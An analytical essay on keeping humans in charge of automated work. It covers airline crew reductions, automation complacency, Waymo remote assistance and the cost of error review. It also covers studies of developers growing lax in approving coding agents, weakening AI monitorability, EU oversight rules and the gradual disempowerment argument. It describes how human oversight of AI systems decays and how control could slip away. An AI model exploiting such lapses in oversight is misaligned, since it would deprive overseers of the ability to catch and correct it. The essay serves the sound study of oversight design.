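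Models that predict a fast takeoff differ most in how much harder they assume each improvement becomes once machines do the research. Earlier cases of automation can't be used to estimate this, because people did all the research on looms, tractors and telephone switches. Those cases also provide little evidence about how long the last tenth of a job takes to automate, which is when most of the speed-up arrives. Cotton mills still needed people more than a century after machines had taken over 98 percent of the labour in a yard of cloth. The last 2 percent of AI research might need people for as long, but unlike looms, AI systems could do some of the research needed to automate the remaining work.

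## Whether people can stay in charge of work they no longer do

Even if AI did nearly all AI research, people might still check its results and decide whether to let it continue. Many people hope that such oversight roles will be the last that machines take over. But people would stay in charge only if firms and governments kept them in these roles, and if they could notice and correct the machines' mistakes. Airlines have decades of experience with both problems.

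### Airline cockpits

Airline crews grew before they shrank. Until 1931, American carriers flew many of their routes with a single pilot, according to a history in *World* (1981), the Federal Aviation Administration's staff magazine. A federal rule then required a copilot on larger aircraft. After the Second World War, pilots complained that four-engine airliners were too complicated for two people. The twin-engine DC-3 had 188 instruments, switches and other items to attend to, while the four-engine DC-6 had 445. In 1948 regulators required a flight engineer on the heavier four-engine airliners. Some crews also included a navigator and a radio operator. *Going It Alone* (Werfelman, 2018) quotes an Airbus training executive as saying that crews went from five people to three in the 1960s.

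Flight engineers were the next to lose their jobs, although by then their work was mostly oversight. The first flight engineers were mechanics, and on some flying boats they could repair an engine in the air. By 1961 they mainly monitored instruments. As automatic systems took over more of that monitoring, manufacturers designed jets for two pilots and no flight engineer.

Rules and unions kept some people in the cockpit who had little to do there. The DC-6 had no station for a flight engineer, so after the 1948 rule he sat in a spare seat and couldn't reach the controls. When jets arrived, American Airlines and others avoided strikes by carrying a fourth crew member with no real duties. United Airlines had to fly the two-pilot Boeing 737 with a crew of three until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. Crew sizes in those years are therefore poor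 evidence of how many people the aircraft needed.

That year a presidential task force settled the American dispute by concluding that two people could safely fly the new jets and that safety did not justify a third (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981, *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*). Supporters of three-person crews wanted another pair of eyes and someone to share the work in an emergency. Their opponents replied that a third person with too little to do would get bored and distract the others. No scheduled American passenger flight had a fatal accident in 1980, when two-person crews flew 42 percent of departures. That record is reassuring about two-person crews, but it can't show whether they were safer than crews of three.

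#### The dispute over a single pilot

Aircraft manufacturers propose leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long flights can carry fewer pilots. European guidance already allows a pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes, but the proposal would leave the other pilot alone for two hours or more.

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), written for the EU's aviation regulator, used simulators, a survey and earlier research to study flights with only one pilot at the controls. It found that a second pilot does several things that equipment can't yet do as well. Pilots check each other's decisions. In one simulated emergency, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot returned. Pilots also notice that a colleague is incapacitated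 in about 90 seconds on average, and can recognise a wide range of signs, such as sweating or illogical inputs to the aircraft's systems. A sleeping colleague is a poor substitute for one who is awake, because a pilot who has just woken up may need 35 minutes to think clearly again.

The regulator, EASA, concluded that safety equivalent to two-pilot flight "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. It first wants evidence from ordinary two-pilot flights that new equipment is useful. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of all their planned systems, so EASA's conclusion doesn't prove that flying with one pilot would be dangerous. Rutten and colleagues also doubted that airlines would save money unless regulators let pilots work longer shifts.

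Unions are campaigning against the proposal, as they did against two-person crews. In December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* that it was joining the pilots' campaign. The unions have jobs to protect, but they have better evidence this time. *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (Walsh, 2026) reports that nearly 77 percent of pilots surveyed by a European pilots' association had briefly fallen asleep in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. American regulators have also recently become stricter about some smaller jets. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let about 1,250 business jets fly with one pilot.

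The second pilot has outlasted the flight engineer partly because either pilot can fly the whole aircraft. That is more encouraging for overseers who can do the work they oversee than for those who only watch it.

### How supervisors lose the skill they need

Pilots also spend much of each flight supervising an autopilot. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this kind of work is so difficult. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Failures tend to happen in unusual conditions, so the person has to handle the hardest cases with little practice.

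Bainbridge described several problems. People can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. Manual skills fade without use, and so does the ability to recall what to do. An operator also needs time to work out what state the process is in, and an emergency may not allow it. If a company uses a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than people, a person can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

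She also pointed out that the first supervisors of an automated plant had usually run it by hand. Their successors would not have, so a company could be satisfied with its human backup for years and then lose it as people retired. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

Later evidence supports parts of her argument. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without the map display. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics looked at colonoscopies that doctors did without AI. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of them before the clinics introduced AI and in 22 percent afterwards.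 This fall happened within months rather than over a generation, though other changes at the clinics could explain some of it.

### Why Google stopped asking drivers to pay attention

Google's self-driving car project ran into the attention problem in about 2012, when it let employees try a system that drove on motorways but needed them to watch the road. John Krafcik, who later ran the project, by then called Waymo, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had caught people putting on makeup, using their phones and napping at up to 56 miles an hour. He said they struggled to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around the car. Google gave up on driver assistance and worked only on cars that needed no driver.

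Google's system worked well enough that drivers stopped paying attention, but it still could not drive without them. Google therefore decided to skip the assisting phase. Other carmakers kept selling driver assistance, so this problem does not force every company to skip that phase.

Waymo still employs people to help its cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Many of those cars are parked or charging, so each assistant covers fewer moving cars than that. The fleet drives over four million miles a week, which would take about 200,000 hours if the cars average 20 miles an hour. Keeping 70 assistants on duty provides 11,760 hours a week (70 × 168), so each would cover about 17 moving cars.

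These assistants have little control over the cars. They answer questions when a car requests help, rather than watching continuously, and the car can reject their advice. They resemble the operators Licklider described in 1960, who were there mainly to help the machine. But the cars may not always reject bad advice. Senator Markey's office, which investigated seven driverless car companies in 2026, says a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on the companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous instructions. Remote staff can therefore cause harm, even though they can't prevent most accidents.

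### What it costs to catch an error

A firm may decide to remove its overseers even if they do their job well. Suppose a person charges $100 to review a case and catches 80 percent of the machine's errors. If *c* is the cost of a review, *e* the machine's error rate and *d* the share of errors the reviewer catches, then:

cost per error caught = c / (e × d)

| Machine's error rate | Cases reviewed per error caught | Cost per error caught |
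|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | $2,500 |
| 0.5% | 250 | $25,000 |
| 0.05% | 2,500 | $250,000 |

The reviewer catches the same share of errors in every row, but each time the machine makes a tenth as many errors, the same amount of review catches a tenth as many. If an average error costs the firm $10,000, review saves money in the first row and loses money in the others.

In practice, reviewers probably get worse as errors become rarer. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for a target object. They missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. If the reviewer's catch rate in the second row were 60 percent instead of 80, each error caught would cost about $33,000. Reviewers can also add to the cost by overruling correct answers, as many people did in the team experiments.

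Review can still pay when a few errors are disastrous. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 errors cost $1,000 each and the other one costs $100 million, so that the average error costs about $101,000. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, reviewing enough cases to come across one error costs an average of $20,000. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of both ordinary and disastrous errors easily saves more than that. If she still catches 80 percent of ordinary errors but only 20 percent of disastrous ones, she saves an average of $20,800 per error, which barely covers the cost of review. If she catches only 10 percent of the disastrous ones, review loses money. Whether she is worth keeping depends mainly on how well she catches disastrous errors, which she may never have seen before.

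A firm may also stop reviewing too soon because other people pay for its mistakes. If an error costs the firm $10,000 and its customers another $40,000, spending $25,000 to catch it saves money overall but loses money for the firm. If the firm had to cover its customers' losses, it would have a reason to keep the reviewer even without a rule requiring one.

### How people supervise AI agents

Software developers are among the first workers to supervise AI agents every day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how they use Claude Code, which by default asks permission before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

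Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. And 17 percent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has little to do with oversight. Most importantly, the data do not show how many mistakes users failed to notice.

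People seem to be less involved in complicated work. A person took some part in 87 percent of the simplest actions taken through Anthropic's programming interface, but only 67 percent of the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labelled them as involving a person when they didn't. Claude partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But this oversight depends on Claude recognising when it needs help, and it wouldn't ask if it were confidently wrong.

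Independent data also show that users stay active. *SWE-chat* (2026) finds that they interrupt coding agents about as often as Anthropic's newer users do, and correct or object to the agent's work after roughly 46 percent of prompts. Even so, when an agent wrote all the code, a security scanner found about four times as many new vulnerabilities per line as in code that people wrote alone. Code that people and agents wrote together was only slightly worse than human code. The projects may have differed in other ways, but users evidently missed some vulnerabilities despite objecting often.

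The best evidence of declining scrutiny comes from open-source software, where people decide whether to accept code from AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last tenth, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while comments per review fell by 22 percent. The approval rate for code written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

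Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because they would expect reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents to keep inspecting the code as closely. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and the study can't settle the question because it has no direct measure of code quality. However, a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the date did, which counts against the idea that the agents just got better.

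Frequent requests for permission can also make people stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a short installation script doesn't show what is in the script. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93 percent approval rate for agents' requests. That would be reasonable if 93 percent of the requests were harmless, so the rate alone can't show whether users were careless.

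The tools supervisors rely on may also be getting less effective. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening.

### Oversight that the law requires

Governments can still require human review if it starts to cost more than it saves. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand a system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two qualified people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts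 on it.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk rules. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. If AI improves quickly before the rules take effect, some overseers may by then be much less capable than the systems they oversee.

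The law can give someone the power to overrule a machine, but it can't ensure that she will know when to do so. In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make a flawed algorithm look safe. An official who approves hundreds of decisions a day may technically comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act and catch almost no errors, though a regulator could argue that such oversight isn't effective.

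Testing whether oversight improves results requires comparing results with and without it. A rule put the flight engineer in the DC-6's spare seat, and airlines saw no use for him. A rule also requires the second pilot, but the simulator studies suggest flights would be less safe without her. American insurance rules require a physician to do the final reading of a scan, whether or not it improves the diagnosis. Employment figures don't show which of these jobs improve results, so a large number of people in oversight roles would not show that people were still in control.

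There can be good reasons to require human involvement even when it doesn't make decisions more accurate. Someone who loses a welfare payment may want to explain her situation to an official who can change the decision, and a court may need to hold someone responsible. But if the purpose is to let people appeal, the official needs the time and authority to hear them. Requiring an official to approve every decision in advance would do little for someone who wants to appeal.

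### Gradual disempowerment

A firm that stops reviewing each decision may be acting sensibly, but if every firm and government department does the same, people could lose more control than any one firm or department intended. Jan Kulveit and co-authors make a broader version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

Their argument starts from the idea that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can therefore influence institutions by quitting, striking or refusing to cooperate, as well as by voting. If AI does the same work better or more cheaply, competition pushes each institution to use it. Institutions then depend less on people and have less reason to respond to them.

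The losses can then reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of their money without workers can spend it on lobbying, a government that gets most of its taxes from those companies needs the public's support less, and AI systems that produce most news and entertainment can shape what the public wants. Kulveit and co-authors think people could permanently lose their influence this way, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI system that set out to take power.

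Countries that live on oil revenue offer a limited test. Their governments need less tax from ordinary people, and many are not very accountable to the public. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Democratic institutions can evidently survive when a government depends less on its citizens, at least while the country still needs their work.

One objection to the argument is that people don't need to do work to control it. Shareholders rarely know how to run the companies they own, but they can judge the results and replace the managers. This works because they can rely on accountants, courts and rival managers to tell them when something is wrong. If AI did all of those jobs too, shareholders could still give orders but would find it much harder to tell whether anyone had followed them.

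Critics also point out that AI could strengthen people's influence. Everyone could have an AI adviser that read proposed laws, warned of threats to their interests and negotiated for them. These advisers would have to be loyal to their users. Kulveit and co-authors reply that even loyal AI might not be enough, because competition could still push users to give up control they would all prefer to keep. For example, a person who insisted on understanding every investment might earn less than a neighbour who let an AI system decide. But good advisers might also help people agree on limits, so the outcome would depend partly on whether AI improved cooperation faster than it increased the pressure to compete. *Cyborg periods* similarly suggests that automating coordination before the activities that give AI systems power could reduce the risk of catastrophe.

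Pensioners are another counterexample, since they keep their votes and property long after they stop working. But they live among workers who expect to retire and so have a reason to protect pensions. Those protections might not last if hardly anyone worked.

Kulveit and co-authors describe a plausible way for people to lose control, but they can't show how likely it is. Their strongest point is that a firm or government that keeps a person involved bears the cost, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else. This gives governments a reason to protect some oversight that firms would drop, but not a reason to require a person to approve everything.

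### Ways to keep oversight useful

To compare the options using the review example, suppose a firm's AI system handles 100,000 cases a year and gets 0.5 percent of them, or 500, wrong. A review still costs $100, and reviewers still catch 80 percent of the errors in the cases they see.

| What people review | Cases | Annual cost | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100,000 | $10 million | 400 | $25,000 |
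| A random 2% | 2,000 | $200,000 | 8 | $25,000 |
| The 5% with the highest stakes | 5,000 | $500,000 | 20 | $25,000 |
| The 5% that a second AI system finds most suspicious, containing 80% of the errors | 5,000 | $500,000 | 320 | About $1,600 |

Approving each action catches the most errors in the table, but it is expensive and assumes that reviewers stay alert through 100,000 cases. Anthropic argues against requiring it for AI agents, saying it would slow them down without necessarily making them safer. The company sells agents, so it benefits from lighter rules, but the evidence on automatic approval supports its argument. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that one firm's developers also started by approving every action and stopped as they gained confidence. Approval may therefore be more useful for learning how an agent behaves than for controlling it in the long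 term.

Random sampling is a good way to detect a general decline in quality, but it catches too few errors to be a reliable way to stop a single disaster. If the error rate rose to 5 percent, reviewers of the same 2,000 cases would find about 80 errors instead of eight.

Setting thresholds according to the stakes makes more sense when a few errors could be disastrous. Each error caught still costs $25,000, but these are the errors most worth catching. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests letting agents take low-risk actions freely, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some altogether. It also suggests making actions reversible, so that people can undo mistakes they didn't catch. Anthropic's models judged only 0.8 percent of the agent actions it sampled to be irreversible. If people had to approve only those, they would face one request for every 125 actions. But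 someone has to recognise the risky actions beforehand, and steps that each look harmless can together cause harm.

AI-assisted review looks by far the cheapest, though the table leaves out the cost of the second AI system. Some developers already use it. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a feature of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, that passes certain final approvals to a separate reviewer agent. The saving depends on the second system catching errors the first one missed. If both miss the same kinds of errors, the suspicious cases might contain only 20 percent of the errors. People would then catch 80 errors a year instead of 320, and might take the smaller number as a sign that the first system had improved.

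Random sampling can expose this. If people also checked a random 2 percent of the cases that the second system passed, they would expect to find about six errors if the system was missing most errors, but only one or two if it was working as intended. The extra 1,900 reviews would cost $190,000 a year. A firm that uses AI to choose which cases people review therefore has good reason to have them review some randomly chosen cases too.

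All of these methods depend on people who can recognise errors. If lack of practice halved the reviewers' catch rate to 40 percent, the AI-assisted method in the table would catch 160 fewer errors a year. At $10,000 an error, it would be worth spending up to $1.6 million a year to maintain the reviewers' skills. Airlines already pay for regular simulator training to maintain pilots' skills, and other firms could have staff do some cases entirely by hand.

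Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that managers take plausible AI output as proof that the organisation can still do the work, so they don't notice the loss of skill until something breaks. Rohde offers no new data on how often this happens, but the hiring figures give some cause for concern. Today's experienced reviewers mostly learned by doing the work themselves, and firms are now hiring fewer of the young people who would learn it next.
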